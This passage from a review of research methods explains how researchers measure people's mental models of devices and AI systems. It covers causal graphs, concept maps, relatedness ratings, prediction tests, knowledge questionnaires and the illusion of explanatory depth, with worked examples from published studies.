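Kim then compared people's graphs with two kinds of expert graph for seven of the objects. One showed which parts physically connect, and the other showed which parts depend on one another to work. (Kim calls them structural and functional, but both would count as structural models in the earlier sense.) Both kinds were accurate, but which was more useful depended on the task. For assembly, the graphs of physical connections yielded 91% of the maximum reward and the graphs of dependence yielded 49%. For troubleshooting, they yielded 72% and 79%.

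People's graphs did much worse than the expert graphs in assembly. For the bicycle, graphs from people Kim had asked about physical support scored 19% of the maximum, compared with 84% for the expert graph. On average, they included about nine of the 13 true connections but also about 29 false ones, and the robot wasted tries on those. The gap was smaller in troubleshooting. For the desk lamp, graphs from people Kim had asked about what the parts do scored 69%, compared with 81% for the expert graph.

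The wording of the question explains some of the failure. To find physical connections, Kim asked whether a part would "maintain its structural integrity" if another part were missing. Taking the chain off a bicycle doesn't damage the pedals, so people could truthfully say yes, which left the graph without a link that matters for assembly. For the desk lamp, this question recovered only 27% of the true connections, while the usual question about the part's job recovered 73%. Kim suggests asking instead whether a missing part would stop another from being correctly positioned during assembly.

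These scores don't measure how well the people themselves would assemble a bicycle. A person with the parts on the floor can see that the chain fits the sprocket, but the simulated robot has only the graph and the results of its tries.

General knowledge can also conflict with the simplified objects in these studies. When Basu and colleagues used o3-mini, an older language model, as the planner for repairing a wall lamp, it suggested checking the connection between the bulb and the lamp's body. Most lamps have a socket there, but this one didn't. Adding a graph the research team had made raised the average reward from 57% to 90% of the maximum. A person who knows real lamps well could lose marks in the same way.

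The group has since tested a robot that helps people with repairs. Higger, Basu and colleagues (2026) found that with causal knowledge of the objects, the robot helped more efficiently and people thought it was more intelligent.

### Concept maps

Every arrow in a causal graph stands for a causal relation. In a concept map, people label each link themselves, so the map can include other relations, such as what a part is for. Two concepts and the labelled link between them make a proposition, for example "motion transmission – is realized by – chain".

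In *Validity of Concept Mapping for Assessing Mental Models of System Functioning*, Schmidt, Rix and colleagues (2024) asked 58 apprentice vehicle mechanics in Germany to make concept maps of a bicycle, a traffic system and the control of fuel temperature. The 39 in their third year had studied fuel temperature control in class, and the 19 in their second year had not. If the maps measure understanding, the third-years should do better only on fuel temperature control.

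The apprentices received the concepts, coloured by type (goal, function, component or property), and had to link them so that the level above a concept explained why it was there and the level below explained how it worked. The researchers scored each map for content and structure. For content, they divided the number of correct propositions about how the system works by the number of propositions in a reference map. A proposition could count as correct even if it was not in the reference map. For structure, they divided the number of links the two maps shared by the total number of distinct links across both. If an apprentice draws 12 links, the reference map has 14 and the two maps share eight, the structure score is 8 ÷ 18, or 0.44.

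For fuel temperature control, the average content score was 0.57 for the third-years and 0.36 for the second-years. The third-years had no such lead for the simple systems. Structure scores showed no benefit from the teaching, at 0.14 for the third-years and 0.16 for the second-years.

The gap in content is somewhat smaller than it looks. The researchers divided the third-years' counts by 27 and the other group's by 31, because they had revised the reference map from 31 propositions to 27 between the groups. Dividing both groups' counts by 31 gives 0.50 and 0.36. The groups also came from different schools, so the lesson on fuel temperature control may not have been the only difference between them.

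The structure scores may be poor because of the reference map. Two vehicle-diagnosis experts who helped make the map would have centred it on the physical connections between components, as in a circuit diagram. Their work consists largely of finding and replacing faulty components. An apprentice with a mental model like theirs would have had to rearrange it to score well. The structure score also penalises reasonable shortcuts. An apprentice who links the wheel's rotation directly to the chain gets credit for content but loses marks for structure, because the reference map has a step in between.

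Schmidt and colleagues did not test whether apprentices with better maps were better at repairing anything.

### Relatedness ratings

People can also produce a network without drawing links or thinking about causes. They rate how closely each pair of concepts is related, and software builds the network from the ratings. The usual method, Pathfinder, removes a direct link between two concepts if a path through other concepts connects them more strongly. With the most common settings, a path's strength equals that of its weakest link. Suppose someone rates "autopilot" and "collision avoidance" as very close, "collision avoidance" and "encounter angle" as fairly close, and "autopilot" and "encounter angle" as distant. Pathfinder keeps the first two links and drops the third. The result resembles the graph that Tatlidil and colleagues get by deleting indirect arrows, but Pathfinder drops links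 based on their strength.

Politowicz, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Pathfinder Networks for Measuring Operator Mental Model Structure*, tried this with a fictitious autopilot. Forty-eight students spent about four minutes reading 13 slides, the first ten of which were the same for everyone. For one group, the last three explained that the autopilot could change speed, and that another aircraft's colour or angle of approach could make it fail to avoid a collision. The other group read about the economics of air travel instead. Everyone then rated how related eight concepts were by placing them on a target, with those more related to the concept in the middle placed closer to it.

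The fuller training had a small effect. Students who received it drew networks that shared an average of 5.21 links with the one the researchers expected, compared with 4.42 for the others, and their networks were more alike. But when the researchers also accounted for links that didn't match, using the same formula as Schmidt and colleagues' structure score, the difference (0.37 against 0.32) was not significant. On a true-or-false test of ten questions, the groups averaged 6.33 and 5.33, and guessing would give 5. The training may have been too short to change much.

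Many of the ratings were also unreliable. Each pair came up twice, once with each concept in the middle, and more than half the time students rated the same pair differently. About two fifths of the students with less training, and a fifth of the others, fell below the usual threshold for consistent ratings.

Politowicz and colleagues averaged each pair of ratings, so their links have no direction. Someone who thinks a bad angle of approach makes collision avoidance fail could give the same rating as someone who thinks collision avoidance changes the angle of approach. Ratings can still tell us about skill. In a 1995 troubleshooting study by Rowe and Cooke, which Politowicz and colleagues cite, people's ratings of how 11 components were related predicted how well they performed.

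## Asking people to predict what the system will do

Instead of using descriptions or graphs, researchers can give people a *prediction test*. They ask people how the system will respond to a given input or after a given change, then run the system to check their answers. Because running the system gives the correct answers, researchers don't need a reference model, which is a big advantage with neural networks.

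Prediction tests work because people with different beliefs about a system often expect it to do different things. If the researcher chooses inputs for which those beliefs lead to different predictions, people's answers can show which belief they hold, even if they couldn't have explained it in an interview.

### Telling three calculator beliefs apart

Mayer and Bayman's calculator users held three different beliefs about which keys trigger the arithmetic. Suppose each user has to predict what the display will show after each key press in the sum 2 + 3 + 4.

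| Key just pressed | Calculates at number keys | Calculates at operation keys | Calculates only at equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| + | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| + | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| = | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Everyone expects 9 at the end, but people who think number keys trigger the calculation differ from the rest in what they expect after the 3, and people who think only equals does differ in what they expect after the second plus. Answers of 3 and then 5 fit only the middle column. If someone answers 5 and then 3, which fits no column, they have either made a mistake or hold a belief the researcher hasn't thought of. Repeating the test with other numbers would help show which.

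Two different beliefs can also produce the same column of predictions. *The Semantic Domains of the Calculator*, a page of course slides, describes a calculator that keeps a running total internally but displays a new total only when the user presses equals or the key that adds to memory. Someone who understood this calculator correctly would expect a 3 after the second plus, and so would someone who thinks it does no arithmetic until equals is pressed. To tell these beliefs apart, the researcher would have to ask what the calculator has stored at that point.

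Displays can mislead users as well. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* mentions a student who decided that the plus and equals keys did nothing, because pressing them didn't visibly change the display. A good test is to ask this student what happens if someone presses 2 and then 3 without pressing plus in between. If the plus key did nothing, leaving it out would make no difference.

### Outputs, changes and errors

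Machine learning researchers use three prediction tasks. Suppose a program estimates apartment prices. In *forward simulation*, people see an apartment and predict the program's estimate. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an apartment and its estimate, and predict what the estimate would be if, say, the apartment had another bathroom. In *error prediction*, they predict whether the estimate will be far from the real price.

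Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed the two simulation tasks in 2017. In their counterfactual task, people change the input themselves until the output changes. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) still uses this version. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal instead had people predict the effect of a change that a program had already made, because this is easier to run at a large scale.

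Of the three tasks, only the counterfactual one directly tests knowledge of causal structure. Changing one input while holding the others fixed is an intervention, so a person who predicts the result correctly has some idea of what that input does. They may still know nothing about the parts between input and output. Forward simulation requires no causal knowledge if the person has noticed that large apartments get high estimates. To predict errors, a person needs to know about apartment prices as well as the program.

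### Apartment prices in New York

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested forward simulation and error detection together. Its four experiments had 3,800 participants in all. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Most had help from a statistical model that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results. Each bathroom, for example, added $350,000.

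One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight features. For each version, one group saw the formula and another saw only the model's estimates. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded estimate, so the four groups with a model differed almost only in how it was presented to them.

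After 10 practice apartments, people predicted the model's price estimate for each of 12 more, saw the estimate, and then gave their own. Those who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's estimates most accurately. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the least accurate, although they had everything they needed to calculate its estimates. Both results held in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw the same apartments at a tenth of the price.

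The formula stayed on the screen while people guessed, so the first result mostly shows that two multiplications are easier than eight. It is weaker evidence about what people would remember of the model later. The eight-feature group's poor guesses are more informative, because these people could see a complete and correct account of the model and still couldn't predict its output well.

Being able to predict the model did not help people catch its mistakes. The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't. The two-feature formula also did not lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their answers.

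Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from noticing that an apartment was unusual. In their fourth experiment, some people saw a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared, which supports this explanation. To catch an error, a person has to notice that a case is strange as well as know how the model will treat it.

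### Keeping people from guessing the truth

Forward simulation is a flawed test of understanding when the system is usually right, because people can predict its outputs well by working out the correct answers themselves. Hase and Bansal used two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. Each was right more than 80% of the time, so someone who knew nothing about the review network could predict its outputs well just by reading the reviews.

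Hase and Bansal removed this advantage by choosing equal numbers of cases that the networks got right and wrong, so that anyone who always predicted the true answer would score 50%. In the forward task, they explained some cases and tested people on others, since an explanation often gives away the output. People had to answer every case, and they predicted the same cases before and after seeing explanations, so the researchers could measure the effect of the explanations.

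Thirty-two undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 answers. Before they saw any explanations, they predicted the network's output correctly about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for income. Hase and Bansal then tried five kinds of explanation. LIME, which approximates the network near one input with a weighted sum of features, raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case, or prototype, raised accuracy on the counterfactual task by about 10 points. No other improvement was statistically significant.

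Even these two results need some caution, because Hase and Bansal reported 20 comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 would look significant by luck even if no method helped. The estimates were also uncertain by roughly nine points either way, so some of the other methods may have helped without the study detecting it.

The network classed one of their film reviews, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive. It switched to negative when a program changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". One explanation method, Anchor, had given "bittersweet" as a condition under which the network would very probably class the review as positive. Anchor's explanation didn't cover what the network would do without that word, which a useful explanation would need to include. After seeing explanations of various kinds, people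 answered correctly only seven times out of 13.

The item also changes three words at once, so a person who predicts the switch may still be wrong about which word caused it. Changing one word at a time would better test understanding of causal structure. The same problem arises with language models, whose inputs are much longer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the counterfactual task to compare two kinds of explanation for a language model's answer, verbal lists of the features that influenced it and reasons the model generates itself.

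People who are given an explanation may learn to predict the explanation instead of the system. *Rules or Weights?* therefore distinguishes predictions that match the AI from predictions that match the simplified model used to explain it. When the AI and the simplified model disagree, a researcher can find out which one the person has learned.

### Learning where an AI goes wrong

People who work with an AI often need to know when to overrule it more than they need to know its exact output. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn an AI's *error boundary*, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. They varied how simple the boundary was to describe, how consistently the AI erred within it, and how many features each case had.

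An AI might inspect machine parts, each of which is red or blue, small or large, and round or square. If the AI misjudges every small red part and nothing else, a worker can learn to check those parts by hand. This is harder if the AI also misjudges large blue square parts. It is also harder if the AI misjudges only two in three of the small red parts, because the worker will then see it succeed on parts that look the same as the ones it misjudges.

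Extra features make the search longer. A worker who suspects that the errors follow one combination of features has 26 combinations to consider with three features and 728 with six. Each feature can take either of two values or not matter, and at least one has to matter, so n features give 3ⁿ − 1 combinations.

Bansal and colleagues found that people understood the AI's errors best when the error boundary was simple and consistent and the cases had few features. Under those conditions, people and AI also performed better together. People could therefore do better with a slightly less accurate AI if its mistakes are easier to anticipate. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI error.

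A person can also know where a system fails but not why. The worker may have learned to check small red parts without realising that the camera picks them up badly. If the factory replaces the camera, the worker's rule will be out of date, and only someone who knew the cause would expect this.

### Estimating how able people think an AI is

Predictions about right and wrong answers also reveal how capable people think a system is. But a low prediction might mean that the person thinks little of the AI or that the person thinks the questions are hard. Item response theory, which educational testers use to separate students' ability from the difficulty of test questions, can deal with this. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, applied it to the scores people expect an AI to get:

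expected score = f(perceived ability − perceived difficulty)

Here *f* turns the difference into a number of correct answers, with some random variation. We can separate ability from difficulty if we ignore the variation and take the expected share of correct answers to be 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). Ana expects an AI to get 6 out of 12 maths questions right and 9 out of 12 questions about cities. Ben expects 9 and 11. From the formula, ability minus difficulty is 0 for maths and 1.1 for cities in Ana's case, and 1.1 and 2.4 in Ben's. They agree fairly closely about how much harder the maths is (1.1 and 1.3), so most of their disagreement is about the AI's ability, which Ben rates about 1.2 higher.

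In January 2023, Kelly and colleagues had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. Two thirds of the participants then saw the true scores. The researchers had chosen AI systems and people with similar scores on each topic, so any difference between the estimates for AI and for other people came from what participants thought of AI.

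Without feedback, people expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, but expected another person to get only 0.8 more. With feedback, they adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even after 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues also compared two versions of the equation, one that gives the AI a single general ability and one that gives it a separate ability for each topic. The second version fitted people's estimates better, so people noticed the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they expected this of a person, although the real scores varied across topics in nearly the same way for AI and people.

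The language models in the study are now old, and people's expectations of AI may have changed since. Even with newer models, an ability score would measure only how well someone expects a system to do, not what they think it contains or how they think it reaches its answers.

### From one answer to the next

In ordinary use, people usually see a few of a system's answers and form expectations about the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of this. People said how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in standard AI tests, on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

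For most random pairs of questions, seeing the system's answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate for the other. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, doesn't make people more confident that the system can do arithmetic. But people's revisions were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, a small language model trained on the survey could identify the pair that did about 81% of the time. People also revised their estimates more often after seeing a wrong answer than after a right one.

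Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to explain why a more capable model can serve people worse. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model can do more, but someone who sees it solve hard calculus problems may trust it with easier ones and get wrong answers. Real models also surprised people. The largest version of Llama-2 correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending, then got a simple sum wrong.

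They then compared people's expectations with the answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569. They also tested a weighting in which wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for someone who needs to be 99% sure before relying on a model. With that weighting, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392.

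The reversal is small. With that weighting, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt that the model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 mean that people gave both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, with a difference of a percentage point or two. The expectations in this comparison also came from the small language model's imitation of people, and nobody chose whether to use GPT-4. The stronger finding is that people were far too confident in every model on the questions it got wrong.

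### Predicting an AI by consulting oneself

Some questions have no correct answer to guide people's predictions. In January 2025, He, Shorrer and Xia (*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, 2025) had 300 people make nine economic choices, such as how much of 100 tokens to bet or give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10% of its average choice. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

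On every problem, people's average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that the chatbot would do what they had done themselves. He and colleagues describe both tendencies with one equation:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

Someone with no bias has ρ = 0 and r = 1, and predicts the AI's choice exactly. A higher ρ means the person's own choice affects the prediction more, and a lower r means the person underestimates how much the AI differs from people.

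Suppose the average person bets 50 tokens, the AI bets 80, and two people both have ρ and r equal to 0.5. A cautious person who would bet 20 predicts 10 + 25 + 15 = 50, which is 30 tokens too low. A bold person who would bet 80 predicts 40 + 25 + 15 = 80, which is correct. The bold person wins the bonus even though the two are equally biased.

He and colleagues found no evidence that people who had used AI more were more accurate. In a second experiment that September, another 300 people predicted the choices of other people. They relied on their own choices to a similar degree but were much more accurate, presumably because other people resemble them more than GPT-4o does. He and colleagues think newer models may come closer to what people expect, but that people will still assume a model shares their preferences. Participants in the first experiment never saw the chatbot choose anything,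 so the experiment measured what they assumed beforehand, not what they would have learned by using it.

### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

As the bold gambler shows, the main weakness of prediction tests is that people can be right without understanding the system. They can assume it will choose as they would, guess the truth, or remember what usually happens. Someone with a surrogate, such as a memorised table of which keys produce which displays, would pass any test that used ordinary inputs.

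People can also know how a system works and still predict it badly. The people who saw the eight-feature formula had the whole causal structure of the price model, but their predictions were poor. The developers of a language model know how each layer computes its output, but they still have to run the model to find out what it will answer. A low score may therefore mean that the person has misunderstood the system, or only that the calculation is too long to do in their head.

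Better questions can distinguish these cases. For example, there could be three users of the two-feature price model, which uses only bathrooms and floor area. One considers only size, having noticed that large apartments get high estimates. Another assumes the model follows the market. The third knows the two inputs but is poor at arithmetic.

| Question | Goes by floor area | Goes by the market | Knows the inputs |
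|---|---|---|---|
| What is the estimate for a typical large apartment? | about right | about right | may be far off |
| What if it had another bathroom and the same floor area? | no change | higher | higher |
| What if it were nearer the subway? | no change | higher | no change |

Only the third user understands the model, and a test made up of typical apartments would rank this user last. The bathroom question works because it separates apartment size from number of bathrooms, which usually increase together. The correct answer to the subway question is that nothing changes, so people who rely on general knowledge get it wrong. Both questions ask only for the direction of the change, so people don't need to be good at arithmetic to answer them.

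These questions would still not distinguish two systems that give the same outputs by different means. To do that, a researcher has to ask about a change inside the system. For example, many users of Gent, the AI agent in Brachman and colleagues' study, thought of it as a search engine. A researcher could ask them what Gent would do if someone turned off its web search. People who think it only looks things up should expect no answer, while those who know that a language model writes the text might still expect an answer, but without reliable sources. The researcher can then turn the search off and check the predictions.

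## Questionnaires and people's ratings of their own understanding

Researchers often measure understanding with a questionnaire, because hundreds of people can fill one in online within minutes. Some questions test what people know, while others ask them to rate how well they understand a system or how satisfied they are with an explanation of it. Researchers may report either kind as a measure of "understanding", but people who rate their understanding at 7 out of 7 can still get the test questions wrong.

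### Two kinds of question

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes a short knowledge test for people who had just learned how language models work. One question is how the models generate text. The options are repeatedly predicting the next word, copying text, using search engines, and following strict rules. Another is how a model usually picks the next word. The options are always taking the most probable word, taking one of the most probable, choosing at random from all words, and taking the least probable.

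People's ratings of their own understanding are not scored against correct answers. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people who had read a chatbot's claims about some data rated how well they understood "the steps the AI agent took", from −3 (did not understand) to +3 (understand completely). *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 user studies, mentions a simpler item, "I understand this decision algorithm". With satisfaction items, people rate the explanation itself, for example whether it "has sufficient detail" or "is useful to my goals". Both examples come from a scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018).

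The researchers in the chatbot study expected people who saw citations to report better understanding than people who saw code or no explanation. Ratings are enough to test that prediction. To find out whether people knew the agent's steps, the researchers would have had to ask a question with a right answer, such as which records the agent had left out.

### Building a knowledge test

The questions should come from a reference model. The one for the home thermostat included the fact that the furnace burns at one constant rate, so a researcher could ask what the furnace does differently when someone in a 60°F house sets the thermostat to 80 instead of 70.

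- It burns hotter.
- It burns at the same rate for longer.
- It burns at the same rate for the same time.
- It burns less hot.

The second answer is right. Test writers call the wrong options distractors, and the best ones come from misconceptions that people have. Anyone who holds Kempton's valve theory should choose the first option, so a wrong answer is evidence of that theory. In the language model test, "search engines" is a good distractor because many users of the AI agent Gent thought of it as a search engine. A weaker question in that test asks for the name of the mechanism that models use for context, which is "attention", and one of the distractors is "excitement". Someone who has merely heard the word "attention" could get this right without knowing what the mechanism does.

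People who guess on four-option questions get a quarter of them right on average. Someone who knows six answers out of 12 and guesses the rest will average 7.5. A common correction subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer, which brings the average back to 6 (7.5 − 4.5 ÷ 3). But this assumes that people who don't know the answer choose blindly. Someone who thinks a thermostat works like a valve will answer a question about the furnace from that belief and get it wrong every time.

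Researchers then try the questions on people. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, developed a 25-question test for schoolteachers in Taiwan. They adapted two questions from an existing test, wrote the other 23 themselves, and had one teacher try out the whole questionnaire. One question asks which task suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's word choices more varied. The correct answer is brainstorming new character designs for a video game, and the wrong options include listing the existing characters' abilities. After collecting the answers, Zhang and colleagues removed questions that didn't fit with the rest of the test.

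They also measured the test's reliability, meaning how consistently its questions separate people who know more from people who know less. For questions marked right or wrong, the usual formula is:

reliability = [k ÷ (k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of p × (1 − p)) ÷ variance of total scores]

Here k is the number of questions and p is the share of people who get a given question right. Suppose a test has 12 questions and half the people get each one right. Then p × (1 − p) is 0.25 for each question and adds up to 3 for the whole test. If getting one question right is unrelated to getting another right, the total scores also have a variance of 3, and the reliability is 0. If some people get most of the questions right and others get most of them wrong, the total scores vary more. If their variance is 9, for example, the reliability is 12/11 × (1 − 3/9), or 0.73.

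Longer tests are usually more reliable. AICOS, a test of knowledge about AI, has a reliability of 0.83 in its 51-question version and 0.71 in its 12-question version, according to *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use AI.

A test can be reliable even if its answer key is wrong. It can also have low reliability even if every question is good, because people can understand some parts of a system without understanding others. Someone may know exactly what a thermostat senses but have no idea how the furnace burns fuel. If many people are like this, a test of the separate facts will have low reliability.

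### Questions that teach

A multiple-choice test has to show people the right answer. Someone who has never wondered how a chatbot chooses its words might read the option "one of the most probable" and pick it because it sounds sensible. The researcher would then record a belief that the person formed while reading the question.

One question can also give away the answer to another. In the language model test, the question about how a model picks the next word comes before the one about how models generate text, and anyone who has read the first can work out the answer to the second. This does little harm in that test, which was meant to check whether people had taken in an explanation, but it would be a serious fault in a study of what users believed beforehand.

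Interviewers can plant ideas too, but they can ask people where a belief came from, while a ticked box doesn't show whether someone held the belief before reading the question. Researchers can reduce the problem by first asking people for an explanation in their own words, on a page they can't return to, and by including "I don't know" among the options.

### The measures of Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Litman

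Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Litman developed some widely cited measures for AI systems that explain themselves. The updated version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), contains four short questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | Who answers | Part of an item | What it is meant to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness checklist | Researchers who did not create the system | "sufficiently complete" | Whether an explanation is good, judged apart from its use |
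| Satisfaction scale | Users who have worked with the system | "I know how the [tool] works" | Whether users feel they understand |
| Curiosity checklist | Users who have asked for an explanation | "I was surprised by the AI's actions" | Why they asked |
| Trust scale | Users | "I feel that it works well" | Whether they have confidence in the system and rely on it |

None of the four questionnaires measures a mental model. The researchers recommend other methods for that, such as having people think aloud, draw diagrams and predict what the system will do. The trust scale includes an item on whether the tool's outputs are "very predictable", but people can agree with it without being able to predict any of them. The researchers define satisfaction as a feeling of understanding and warn that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

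Hoffman and colleagues tested only the satisfaction scale themselves. In 2018, they asked 35 people at a meeting of researchers on explainable AI whether each of nine draft items was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Many found an item about irrelevant details confusing, and it is not in the final scale. Agreement on the items was reasonable, though for some groups of raters it fell below the threshold that Hoffman and colleagues cite. They report a reliability of 0.86.

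They then asked eight students and junior researchers at their own institute to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with so few people, just missed statistical significance. The test was also easy, because the researchers had deliberately made the bad explanations sparse and put false statements in them. A harder test would use an explanation that is fluent and detailed but wrong. Nobody had to demonstrate any understanding, so the results support the scale only as a measure of how satisfied people are.

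The other three questionnaires have less evidence to support them. The trust scale combines items from older scales. Some of those scales had proved reliable, but the new combination may not be. The two checklists are based on earlier research about explanation and curiosity.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they demonstrated it:

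1. People learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, with each step causing the next.
4. They answered a question about each that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
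5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Across several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain how something worked than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as the names of capital cities), film plots or procedures like cooking pasta. Later researchers found the same overestimation in children and in experts.

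People probably overestimate their understanding partly because they mistake knowing the names of parts for knowing what the parts do. Someone who can point to the crank, gears and shaft of a desk fan may feel that they know how it works until they have to say which part turns which. People also have trouble telling when an explanation is complete. They either know the capital of France or they don't, but an explanation of how a zipper works can always include more detail.

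The drop in ratings may have other causes, though. "How does this work?" is ambiguous, and someone who asks it while trying to pair a phone with a speaker probably isn't asking about radio waves. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may therefore rate how well they can operate a device instead of how well they understand its mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) similarly object, in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, that the first rating may be about a different kind of knowledge from the one people later have to explain. If so, a person who rates their understanding of a can opener as a 6 and then a 3 may have been accurate both times. Rozenblit and Keil's training on the scale should have reduced this problem, but people may not have kept the examples in mind through 48 ratings.

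*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports that trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. This is harder to fit with the usual account, because failing to explain a zipper can't reveal a specific gap in what someone knows about rainbows. Perhaps the failure makes people less confident in general, or stricter about what they count as understanding. The second rating is therefore not necessarily an accurate measure of what someone knows, even if it is closer than the first.

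### The illusion with a machine-learning model

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same effect in people learning about an AI system. Participants played private lenders on a loan website. A model made of 100 decision trees predicted each applicant's risk of default from seven features, such as credit history and number of dependants.

The website explained each prediction with Shapley values, which show how many percentage points each feature adds to or subtracts from the average risk of 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by seven points. But the features interacted, so the same number of dependants could have a different effect on another applicant's risk. To understand the whole model, people had to work out how far they could generalise from explanations of single cases.

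A moderator supervised 40 people by video call, all recruited through a university. Another 107 took part online unsupervised and also had five minutes with the predictions alone before they saw any explanations. Everyone rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

| Stage just completed | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
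| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, people chose which of five ranges the model's prediction would fall in, and in the other two they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would give 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3, or about 1.9 correct answers. The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so people had learned something, but only enough to get about one more question right than by guessing.

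Writing an explanation lowered the supervised group's ratings, as it had in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments. The online group's ratings hardly changed until people saw their results. Chromik and colleagues think that explaining something exposes gaps in people's understanding only if they make an effort, and the supervised group did spend longer writing, about 11 minutes compared with seven. This explanation is plausible, but the two groups also came from different populations, and only the supervised group had somebody watching.

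The test required more understanding than a rating of 4 implied. Chromik and colleagues had told people that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features, and that only a 7 meant understanding the effects of particular values and how they interact. Someone could know that credit history matters most, which deserves about a 4, and still choose the wrong range for most applicants. Some of the final drop in ratings may therefore be disappointment at a low mark. Asking people to rank the features would have been a fairer check. Even so, the online group's first rating was 4.33, after they had seen only 16 applicants and the model's predictions for them. Most of them probably didn't yet know which features mattered.

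Chromik and colleagues' explanations raised the online group's ratings significantly, from 4.33 to 4.75. Rong and colleagues found the same pattern across their review, where explanations generally improved how well people thought they understood a model but had mixed effects on how well they did on tests of understanding. Small studies that missed a real benefit probably don't account for the whole difference between ratings and test results. Rong and colleagues counted papers with and without positive effects, so any such study would have counted as one without, but small studies can miss an effect on ratings just as easily.

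### Ratings and test scores for AI in general

In several recent studies, the same people took a knowledge test about AI and rated their own knowledge in a questionnaire. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) explains that the AICOS test was developed partly because many existing scales measured only what people thought they knew.

Verí combined three such studies, of 120, 514 and 2,131 people. The correlations between ratings and test scores were 0.21, 0.04 and 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The combined estimate was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.16. At 0.055, differences in people's ratings would account for about 0.3% of the variation in their scores, so the ratings would be almost useless for identifying who knows more.

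An unreliable test could also produce a correlation near zero, but AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with scores on another knowledge test. The evidence is narrow, however, because all three studies came from one research program and used versions of the same self-rating scale. Verí also notes that the largest study's published correlation and p-value don't match, so that study may have received too much weight.

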